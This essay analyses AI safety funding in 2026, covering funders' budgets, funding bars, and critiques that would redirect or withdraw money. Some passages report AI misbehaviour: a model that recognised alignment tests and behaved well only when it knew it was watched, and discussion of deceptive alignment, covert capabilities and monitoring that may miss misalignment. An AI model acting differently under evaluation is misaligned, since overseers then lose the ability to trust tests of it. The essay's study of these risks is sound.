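# Objections to AI safety funding: those that would redirect the money and those that would withdraw it

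## AI safety funding and the two kinds of objection to it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such harms include people losing control of AI systems, criminals or states misusing them, and a small group using them to gain extreme power. Each is a risk pathway, or route to catastrophe, and work that helps with one may do little for another.

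AI safety divides into branches that a donor can fund separately. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. AI control is work on limiting the damage a system could do if alignment has failed. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and evaluators test what it can do. Governance and policy work concerns laws, standards and international agreements. Information security protects models from theft and sabotage, and capacity building trains and recruits people for all the other branches. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job notice from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, lists teams along roughly these lines. In practice, the branches overlap. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that the money would pay for technical researchers,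 a new technical governance division, and workshops and fellowships, so one grant to FAR.AI can fund work in three branches.

### The money in 2026

The most detailed public tally of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers and donors that the online grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
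|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic funder, formerly Open Philanthropy | 409 | 1,000 | Post by one of its programme leaders |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | Its stated ceiling for all its focus areas |
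| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund in the UK and Sweden | – | 100 | Its plan; over 60 raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process for two large donors | 35 | 64 | Expected payout of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform for joint grants by several donors | 0 | 45 | Expected payout of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
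| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 | Extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin grant programme | – | 10 | Estimate from a €50 million pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | Open grant platform | 6 | 8 | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money its predecessor had left |

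The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 column, and Coefficient accounts for over half of it. Much of the 2026 total is money that funders intend to give. Manifund derived the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. Manifund's own grants database lists $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, while the bulletin lists $40 million.

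Coefficient's $1 billion is a round number, and documents differ on what it covers. The bulletin describes it as money for catastrophic risks, while the job notice applies it to AI and biosecurity together. But in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work reports being on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and counts biosecurity separately. That is up from $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The $1 billion figure is therefore probably a low estimate for AI safety.

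Some dollars also appear in more than one row. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, is paying $29 million of the SFF round. He and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, both joined the first Lightcone round. Lightcone also distributes most of the money the Long-Term Future Fund left behind. Manifund thinks this double counting doesn't change the overall picture, which seems right, since the rows involved are small compared with Coefficient's.

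Governments and companies are mostly missing from the table. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a £27 million alignment research programme, to which companies and philanthropies also contribute. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in a fund of just over $10 million. The table also omits AI companies' spending on their own safety staff.

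### Marginal value and the funding bar

Grantmakers decide how to spend the next dollar, not the whole $1.85 billion. The good that the next dollar or the next worker does is its marginal value, which is usually lower than the average good done so far because funders take the best opportunities first. So a critic can admire the field's record and still think the next grant is a poor one. It is also possible for the next grant to be a good one despite a poor record, if the early money went to the wrong people.

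A funder judges the next dollar against its funding bar, the good per dollar it could achieve with its best alternative grant. GiveWell, which finds and funds cost-effective global health programmes, explains in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it sets its bar at the level where it expects to fund everything it finds above it. A bar set this way falls when the funder gets more money. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its bar from eight times its benchmark to six, and it estimates that this may allow it to make around $90 million in grants that year that it would otherwise have refused.

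Coefficient did something similar for its global health and wellbeing grants, halving the bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). At 1,000x, a grant has to do as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or buy a year of healthy life for every $100. Coefficient explains in the same post why bars should be equal across programmes: if two programmes have different bars, a funder can do more good with the same money by moving some of it to the programme with the higher bar. Every proposal to shift money into or out of AI safety relies on this reasoning.

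The bar also explains why a funder turns down work that it believes in. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a shortage of staff was leaving millions of dollars unspent. A commenter replied by naming five organisations that could each usefully absorb another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that some groups could put more money to good use and still fall short of "our ROI bar on the current margin" (ROI is return on investment). In other words, the extra work would help, but less than something else would. He also said that some grantees want a wider spread of funders and that his team had no time to investigate, among other reasons.

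Because funders' bars depend on how much money they expect, the bars can move without anyone learning anything about AI risk. Funders expect much of the new money to come from shares in AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely those companies were to lose, say, 80 percent of their value within two years, and one thought 10 percent was, if anything, too low. After such a crash, funders would raise their bars and reject some grants that clear them today. Another of Chen's respondents suggested that this might not matter much, because safety money would be worth less if AI had stalled.

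### What a grant is worth

The value of a single grant has four parts:

**value of a grant = (probability of catastrophe × fraction of that risk the grant removes × what is at stake) − any harm the grant does**

The net value of a grant is V = p × f × S − H, where p is the probability of catastrophe and f is the fraction of that probability the grant removes. If p is 10 percent and f is a thousandth, the grant lowers the probability to 9.99 percent. The stakes, S, may be the lives of people now alive or may also include all later generations, and this choice changes the result enormously. H covers all the harm the grant does, including any increase in the probability of catastrophe, so f is never negative. If a grant affects several risk pathways, the funder calculates p × f × S for each and adds the results. The funder then divides V by the cost of the grant and compares the answer with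 the bar.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave the informal version when Smith asked how the organisation's philosophy differs from the Gates Foundation's. Berger brought up Coefficient's early interest in AI and explained, "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". His explanation covers p and S but leaves out f and H, which much of the disagreement is about.

*Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a Coefficient writer on the Jones Act, an American law that restricts shipping between US ports. The writer calculates that at the 1,000x bar, Coefficient would pay $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the law ten years early. This implies that the 1 percent chance is worth $1.7 billion in Coefficient's units and early repeal itself $170 billion. The calculation for an AI grant has the same structure, but nobody has a comparable economic estimate for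 S, and f is close to guesswork.

Critics of AI safety funding dispute different terms. Those who think the danger is exaggerated dispute p. In 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimate of p. Critics who prefer other work within the field mostly dispute f, because they think one branch removes more risk per dollar than another, though some dispute how p divides among the pathways. Those who would rather fund malaria nets may accept every term but argue that the funding falls short of the bar, or they may refuse to count distant generations in S. Critics who think the work backfires argue that H is larger than the rest of the expression. The most sceptical critics argue that nobody can estimate H or f well enough to know whether V is above or below zero.

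### Redirecting or defunding, size or sign

A redirecting critique would change which branches of AI safety receive funding but keep the total roughly the same. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) is an example. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many AI safety donors come from it. Williams thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and wants "humanists" to take the lead. A donor persuaded by this would look for different grantees but have no reason to give less.

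If a defunding critique is right, the funder it is addressed to should give the field no more money. The clearest example is a donor's conclusion that bednets save more lives per dollar than any AI safety grant on offer.

The second distinction is between size critiques and sign critiques. A size critique holds that the work's benefit is positive but smaller than claimed. Smith mentions critics in the AI industry who think safety fears are overstated, which is a size critique if they accept that the work does some good. A sign critique holds that the work does net harm, so that V is negative. The subtitle of Rao's *EA Safety* (2026) has this form: "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." If the remedy is itself a problem, funding more of it makes things worse.

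Some critics doubt the size of the funding's effect, and others doubt whether the effect is positive. Each group includes some who would redirect the money and some who would withdraw it.

| | Redirecting | Defunding |
|---|---|---|
| **Size critique** | Interpretability helps, but the same researchers would remove more risk by working on AI control. | AI safety helps, but every branch falls below what global health grants achieve per dollar. |
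| **Sign critique** | One policy campaign does net harm; its money should go to other AI safety work. | Safety work as a whole brings dangerous systems closer; no branch should receive money. |

The top left cell is easy to misread in real disputes. In a comment on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a user named Buck wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall". His reason was the "opportunity cost of people who worked on it", meaning that those people could have done something better. Although his claim sounds like a sign critique, he was comparing V with the bar, and his reason doesn't require H to be large.

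SFF provides an example of the bottom left cell. In 2026 its organisers set up a panel of outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals, because people disagreed about whether such grants would do more good than harm. Manifund also reports that the organisers do not want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. These disputes are about whether particular grants do net harm, and a donor who accepts a negative opinion on one can still fund others. To justify defunding AI safety altogether, a critic has to show that every branch of the work is harmful, or that the remaining branches are not good enough to fund.

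That last condition matters for size critiques too. As money moves from one branch to others, each extra dollar does a little less good there than the one before. The critique redirects the money if the other branches can absorb all of it above the bar. Otherwise, the remainder leaves the field, even though the critic never asked for that.

The two kinds of fault also call for different evidence. A size critic has to know the bar, because a grant worth half of what its supporters claimed may still beat the alternatives. A sign critic only has to show that V is below zero, since the grant would then be a mistake even for a donor with no better use for the money.

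### Whose money

An objection to funding AI safety has to specify the funder, because different funders would put the money to different uses instead. The argument that the money should go to global health applies most clearly to Coefficient, which funds both and has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Some objections apply only to philanthropists. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that money from people who profess concern for distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Even if this criticism is right, it gives a government no reason to close a research programme.

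A government weighs safety research against other public spending and, unlike a donor, can also pass laws. Berger argued to Smith that philanthropy should build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that self-regulation by companies isn't necessarily desirable. A critic could argue instead that the state should pay and donors should stop, which is a defunding critique for donors but a request for more money from the state. For companies, the alternative to safety research is often product development. Someone who thinks safety research is a poor use of charity might still want AI developers to pay for it, because they would otherwise spend the money on speeding up AI rather than on bednets.

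People choosing a career have limited working years to give, and an additional worker may be worth much more to the field than an additional dollar. Coefficient Giving says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Both statements come from an organisation that was trying to recruit. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that thousands of able people usually answer such appeals and are then told they are not the ones wanted. Another noted that the junior hires Muehlhauser cited as encouragement had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

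## The risk is lower than claimed, but the work still deserves money

Some prominent critics of the case for AI risk argue that the probability of catastrophe is lower than claimed, sometimes much lower, but they support AI safety work and have never called for its funding to end. These positions are compatible because a grant worth many times the funding bar at the higher probability can still clear it at the lower one.

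### Garfinkel's tenfold cut

In 2020 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released a long interview with Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He mainly criticised the argument of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which had persuaded many researchers and donors to take the danger seriously. In outline, Bostrom argues that someone may quite suddenly build an AI far more capable than any human, that most of the goals it could have are bad for people, and that an AI pursuing almost any of them would have reason to gain power and resist correction.

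Garfinkel doubted that AI would improve suddenly. If it improves gradually, he argued, people will see weaker systems fail first and can fix the problems before stronger systems arrive. He also expected developers to get better at giving AI the right goals as they made it more capable. He thought the number of possible bad goals proved little, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Most ways of assembling the parts of a bridge produce something that falls down, but that is little evidence about the bridges people build. He also considered a newer worry, that training might produce a system whose goals differ from the ones it was trained on, but thought that nobody had yet worked out the argument in enough detail.

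He also had doubts about f, the share of the risk that a grant can remove. It is hard to name anything people could have done at the start of agriculture or industrialisation that would foreseeably have improved the world today, so he was wary of assuming that people can steer AI. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where Garfinkel took questions online after the interview, someone replied that the comparison depends on the assumption that progress is slow. If the first human-level AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who shaped it will have had enormous influence. Gradual progress therefore reduces the danger but may also reduce what an early donor can achieve.

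These doubts led Garfinkel to lower, by roughly a factor of ten, his estimate of the chance that an AI accident kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He still wanted the field to grow, and complained in the interview that the world had spent less on AI safety and governance than on the 2017 animated film *The Boss Baby*.

But he would not urge people with good alternatives to switch into AI. Suppose one person thinks she would do fifty times as much good in AI safety as in her next-best career, while a friend thinks he would do three times as much. If both estimates are cut tenfold, she would still do five times as much good in AI safety, but the friend should stay in his current career. A lower estimate changes decisions for people who were already close to indifferent and for grants that barely qualified for funding.

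Garfinkel was also unsure that the field had received too much money and talent in the past. He said that something had gone wrong in how effective altruists reasoned about AI. He recalled that a few years earlier many had thought the risk very high and the criticisms weak, and some had wondered whether there was still time to finish a PhD in machine learning. But so few people were working on AI safety in 2017 that he thought the field may not have received much more than it should have. He added that people should be nervous if they had made the right decisions from badly calibrated beliefs.

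Others in the discussion disagreed about the history. One commenter thought that few individuals had changed their minds and that newcomers had shifted the average, while another said that Garfinkel's account matched their own experience better. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, wrote that he had been pessimistic for reasons the classic arguments mostly did not capture, so refuting Bostrom removes only part of his case. Another commenter wanted to look at particular funding decisions and career moves instead of the average member's beliefs, and was not sure that any had been mistaken.

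Garfinkel's support for more funding is harder to apply to 2026 than his doubts about the risk. His comparison with *The Boss Baby* no longer holds, because funders now expect to spend many times the film's budget in a single year. Someone who shares his estimate of the risk could reasonably think the problem now gets enough money.

His estimate is still a poor reason to cut the field's funding, because it depends partly on safety work being done. He expects people to notice problems in weak systems and fix them in time. Companies will do much of this work anyway, because customers don't want products that misbehave, but safety grants pay for some of it.

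### The Future Fund puts a price on changing its mind

The Future Fund, unlike Garfinkel, had a large budget to reallocate. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that would inform the fund's assumptions about AI. Its interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls, and he thought outsiders had not scrutinised them enough. He strongly suspected that the fund was making at least one of three errors. AI might be "a misguided sideshow", the fund might need to focus on it even more, or the fund might be broadly right about AI but need to work on "entirely different aspects of the problem". He said that learning which ones it was making would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

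The largest prizes were for changing any of three probabilities, two of which concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Beckstead asked readers to imagine that for each human job, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. He counted as AGI any AI that transformed the world about as much as those programs would.

| Proposition | Estimate | $500,000 prize | $1.5 million prize |
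|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The estimates were Beckstead's own betting odds, and he did not claim that his colleagues shared them. He cited, for the 15 percent, an analysis in which Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divides the case for catastrophe into premises and assigns a probability to each. Beckstead thought Carlsmith's numbers were reasonable and his total was perhaps somewhat low. He said he would probably change his own estimate if someone persuaded him that the premises should have very different probabilities.

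He chose to reward only large changes because he thought they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise. He also thought that fewer people aim for changes of that size, and that such attempts have more upside. To reassure entrants who doubted that a funder would admit to having wasted tens of millions of dollars, he arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, to review popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused someone one of the biggest prizes, the entrant could receive $200,000 or more.

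This is about as explicit as any funder has been about which estimates would matter to it, but it is easy to read too much into the thresholds. Beckstead wrote that the alternative figures would significantly alter the fund's thinking, not that it would stop making AI grants at 7 percent, or even at 3. Applying Garfinkel's tenfold cut to 15 percent gives 1.5 percent, well below the 3 percent threshold for the largest prize, and Garfinkel still favoured expanding the field. The 15 percent also covered only loss of control. An entrant who brought that probability below 3 percent would not have addressed the fund's other main worry, that a small group might use advanced AI to gain massive power.

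One objection in the comments on the announcement was that strategic questions matter more than the total probability. Two funders can agree on a total probability of 15 percent and still choose different grants, if one expects the danger to come from careless companies and the other from an unsolved technical problem. Beckstead's own list of errors included working on the wrong aspects of AI, which none of his three probabilities measured. The structure of the prizes also supports the objection. An entrant who persuaded the fund to move all its AI money from one branch to another, without changing any of the three probabilities, could count on at most one of the $50,000 prizes for the analyses that most informed the fund's overall perspective.

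The experiment produced no result. FTX, which financed the fund, filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note in a personal capacity saying it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize.

### Open Philanthropy's contest and the forecasting tournament

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a similar contest the following year. It asked for new considerations about when transformative AI might arrive and how much catastrophic risk it might bring, and received 135 submissions. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists six winners, who shared $225,000. Most argued for less alarm or longer timelines. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors in financial markets do not expect transformative AI within thirty years. David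 Wheaton estimated that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, has less than a 1 percent chance of arising by default. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

Unlike the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy did not tie these prizes to a change in its own estimates. Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. A prize therefore shows that the judges found an entry useful, but not how much it changed their views.

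Open Philanthropy gave the largest single award, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute for work outside the contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

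The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 percent and about 2 percent. Beckstead's 15 percent isn't directly comparable with either pair, because it was conditional on AGI arriving by 2070 and included disasters short of extinction. Still, both groups' estimates were well below those of many people in the field.

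The organisers had hoped that discussion and cash prizes for accuracy would bring the two groups closer to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this didn't happen. A funder looking for a better value of p was left with two values and no agreed way to choose between them.

Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored 38 of the 172 questions and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance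 of that happening by then, and experts had given 8.6 percent.

There is little evidence that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction too. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. But anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on powerful AI being far away should now raise it because of the AI results. Those results are much less relevant to the estimate of a superforecaster who expected powerful AI but thought people would keep control of it.

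Schukraft reported no change in grantmaking as a result of the contest or the tournament, and the organisation's spending on AI safety has since grown severalfold. It could have accepted the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent in full and still found grants worth making, because even that risk implies about 30 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. Whether the grants are worth making depends on how much they reduce the risk, which the tournament did not estimate.

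### Low risk because the models are limited

Garfinkel and the forecasters were estimating the risk from AI that did not yet exist. AI companies now publish risk assessments of their existing models, and the ratings are often low. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Among other dangers, the report assesses the risk that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting, and rates it "low". The previous report had rated it "very low", as the security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

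METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk were higher, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

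Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It requested no redactions, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

The grounds for the rating matter because Anthropic's case rests on three claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The second is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to detect is very unlikely. The third is that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If the models become capable enough to make the first claim false, the case depends on the other two. The reviewers criticize those two, and alignment research, AI control and evaluations are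 the branches of AI safety that could strengthen them.

The rating depends on the models' limited capabilities, so it applies only to the models assessed, and AI companies are working hard to remove those limits. The p in a grant's value covers every year in which the grant could make a difference, including years when the models will be far stronger. A donor who wanted to leave the field would have a much stronger case if the same rating came from alignment training that demonstrably worked and monitoring that reliably caught the exceptions. The donor could then argue that more research would add little.

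METR's other reviews in 2026 suggest that the margin is shrinking, at least for the risk that AI will speed up its own progress by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR did not think the company's report adequately supported the claim, but accepted the rating because the model was not capable enough. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that the catastrophic risk from mid-July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. ai.rud.is adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research and development had saturated, so they could no longer measure how much more capable a new model was.

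A donor also cannot assume that developers will wait for better safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's current safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

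Today's low risk could still be a reason to spend later. A donor might hold the money until models are strong enough to show the failures that researchers want to study, which might make the research better. But it is hard to know when to start. Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a donor who waits for the rating to rise may have too little time to use the money well.

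## The money should go to different work within AI safety

Many critics object mainly to how AI safety money is spent, not to how much there is. Some would rather fund work on laws and on defences outside the AI models. Others think the field neglects dangers other than misaligned AI, and technical researchers disagree about which of their programmes should grow.

### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the main defences against AI misuse must be outside the models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they give the example of a criminal who finds employees' personal details on social media, sends each employee a fake, personalised email to steal their password, and then exploits their accounts. A request for one persuasive email doesn't show whether it comes from a criminal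 or a marketing department, so the developer must either deny honest users a useful tool or let the criminal have the email. Defences outside the model, such as email filters, browser protections and staff training, work whoever wrote the message.

They reason the same way about other dangers. They would screen purchases of the materials used to make biological weapons, and give defenders powerful AI to find flaws in their own software before hackers do. They say they are "not against model alignment", and credit it with making chatbots less harmful and slowing down casual attackers. But they would stop relying on it as the main defence and give up trying to keep powerful models from spreading. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of work they would support instead: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building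 the technical and policy skills that defence requires, taking measures that help however AI develops, and taking measures that assume people stay in control of it.

The main premise of this argument is that harm depends on context a model lacks. It is a good premise for misuse, and safeguards inside models can be weak even where the danger is obvious. For example, some developers try to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

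Narayanan and Kapoor need a different argument for misalignment. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further observation might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled whether it would. They expect organisations to try out an AI system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misread its instructions would fail early. They regard a system that pretends to be well behaved as an engineering problem, though an important one.

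A trial period screens out a bad system only if the system behaves the same way after the trial, and a recent test gives reason to doubt that it always will. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that researchers caught the problem, which is how engineering is supposed to work. But the researchers caught it with interpretability, so this answer also supports funding technical research.

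A second reply is that a donor's money may add less to resilience than to AI safety research. Companies already spend far more on cybersecurity than philanthropists spend on AI safety, and a grant for better email filters may add little to what banks and email providers would buy anyway. Almost nobody except safety funders and AI developers pays for research on how future models might deceive their developers. The advice to invest in resilience is therefore easier for governments to follow than for donors, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly address governments.

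They have since given this advice more urgently, warning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that policymakers who fail to invest heavily in resilience will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Restricting who can have AI depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They separate this argument from their prediction that AI will change the labour market slowly, so someone who thinks they were wrong about the economy can still accept what they say about misuse, although faster progress would leave less time to build the defences. Conversely, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks they are probably closer to right about jobs in 2035, but rejects the idea that a technology which might change what it means to be human is a normal one.

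### MIRI's turn to policy, and the politics of spending more

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to study alignment. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree on an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people.

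MIRI and Narayanan disagree sharply about the danger, but both think alignment research should not be the main defence. MIRI considers extinction the likely result if AI development continues, and thinks research removes almost none of that risk. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Kapoor, sums up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor think the more alarming part of the risk may be zero and that other defences cover the rest.

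MIRI also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about which policies to fund. The halt that MIRI wants is a far more drastic version of the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unworkable. A donor persuaded by both that policy deserves more money still has to choose between them.

The usual reply to MIRI is that research can be worth funding without solving alignment outright. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, complained under the DeepMind post that whole areas of the field no longer even tried to solve misalignment. A commenter answered that most progress comes from modest, partial improvements. Ngo also thinks MIRI gave up too early. He credits it with having sought a fundamental understanding of intelligence, which he believes is still possible.

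Ngo (2025) nevertheless makes his own case for more political thinking in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*. He argues that AI safety has grown from a small intellectual movement into one that affects national politics. A failed start-up loses only its investors' money, but a movement that shapes regulation can do damage on a large scale, so he thinks funders can no longer simply back long shots and hope for a few huge successes. He expects almost everyone to worry about AI as it becomes more powerful, which would give the field plenty of supporters but not a good idea of what they should do.

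Ngo describes a split that already makes this difficult. People who fear that AI will let small groups build terrible weapons want central control over it, while those who fear a dictatorship or an all-powerful company want control spread widely. Each side's remedy makes the other's problem worse. Ngo would support work on institutions with strong checks and balances, on how governments could use AI to govern better, and on the political trends of the coming decades. He also planned to offer bounties of roughly $2,000 to $5,000 for analyses of what the movement had got wrong.

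It is hard to tell when such thinking is any good. Ngo recommends acting virtuously at this scale, and one commenter replied that this is not enough for anyone to decide what to do. Another reader checked his claim that regulation explains why the American economy has outgrown Europe's, and calculated that population growth accounts for almost the entire gap. That error was easy to find because the figures were public. An error in a theory about the next twenty years of politics could take twenty years to show, and until then a funder would have little besides the author's reputation to judge it by.

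A more immediate problem with funding advocacy is that few organisations could use the money. Leicht, in *The Flood*, counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington, most of which think alike about tactics. He warns that if a great deal of money passes visibly through so few groups, it will provoke opponents and make politicians suspicious. Heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI. Leicht wants the money to reach a wider range of groups and candidates across the political spectrum. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that the field may get what it wants only if it attracts a broader base among the public. Until a wider range of groups exists, a dollar moved from research to advocacy in Washington may do much less than the average policy dollar has done so far.

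### Power in too few hands

The most active campaign for a neglected risk pathway concerns the people who control AI rather than misaligned AI. Power is fairly spread out today, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, the richest country receives at most a quarter of the world's income, and even the largest company receives less than 1 percent. But many people expect the leading AI projects to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. If those systems replace human workers, most people will lose the economic and political influence that comes from being needed, and whoever controls the systems could gain it.

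William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thinks funding has not kept up with this danger. In a comment on the forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human*, he guessed that AI safety still receives ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on AI-enabled concentration of power. He was counting only the effective altruism and AI safety communities, and by "AI safety" he meant the narrower field that excludes power concentration. If his ratio held for the $1.85 billion that funders expect to spend in 2026, about $18 million to $170 million would go to preventing concentration. He gave no tally to support his guess, but *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* gives a similar impression. Its writer, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, hopes to have overlooked a body of good work on the subject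 but suspects that there isn't one.

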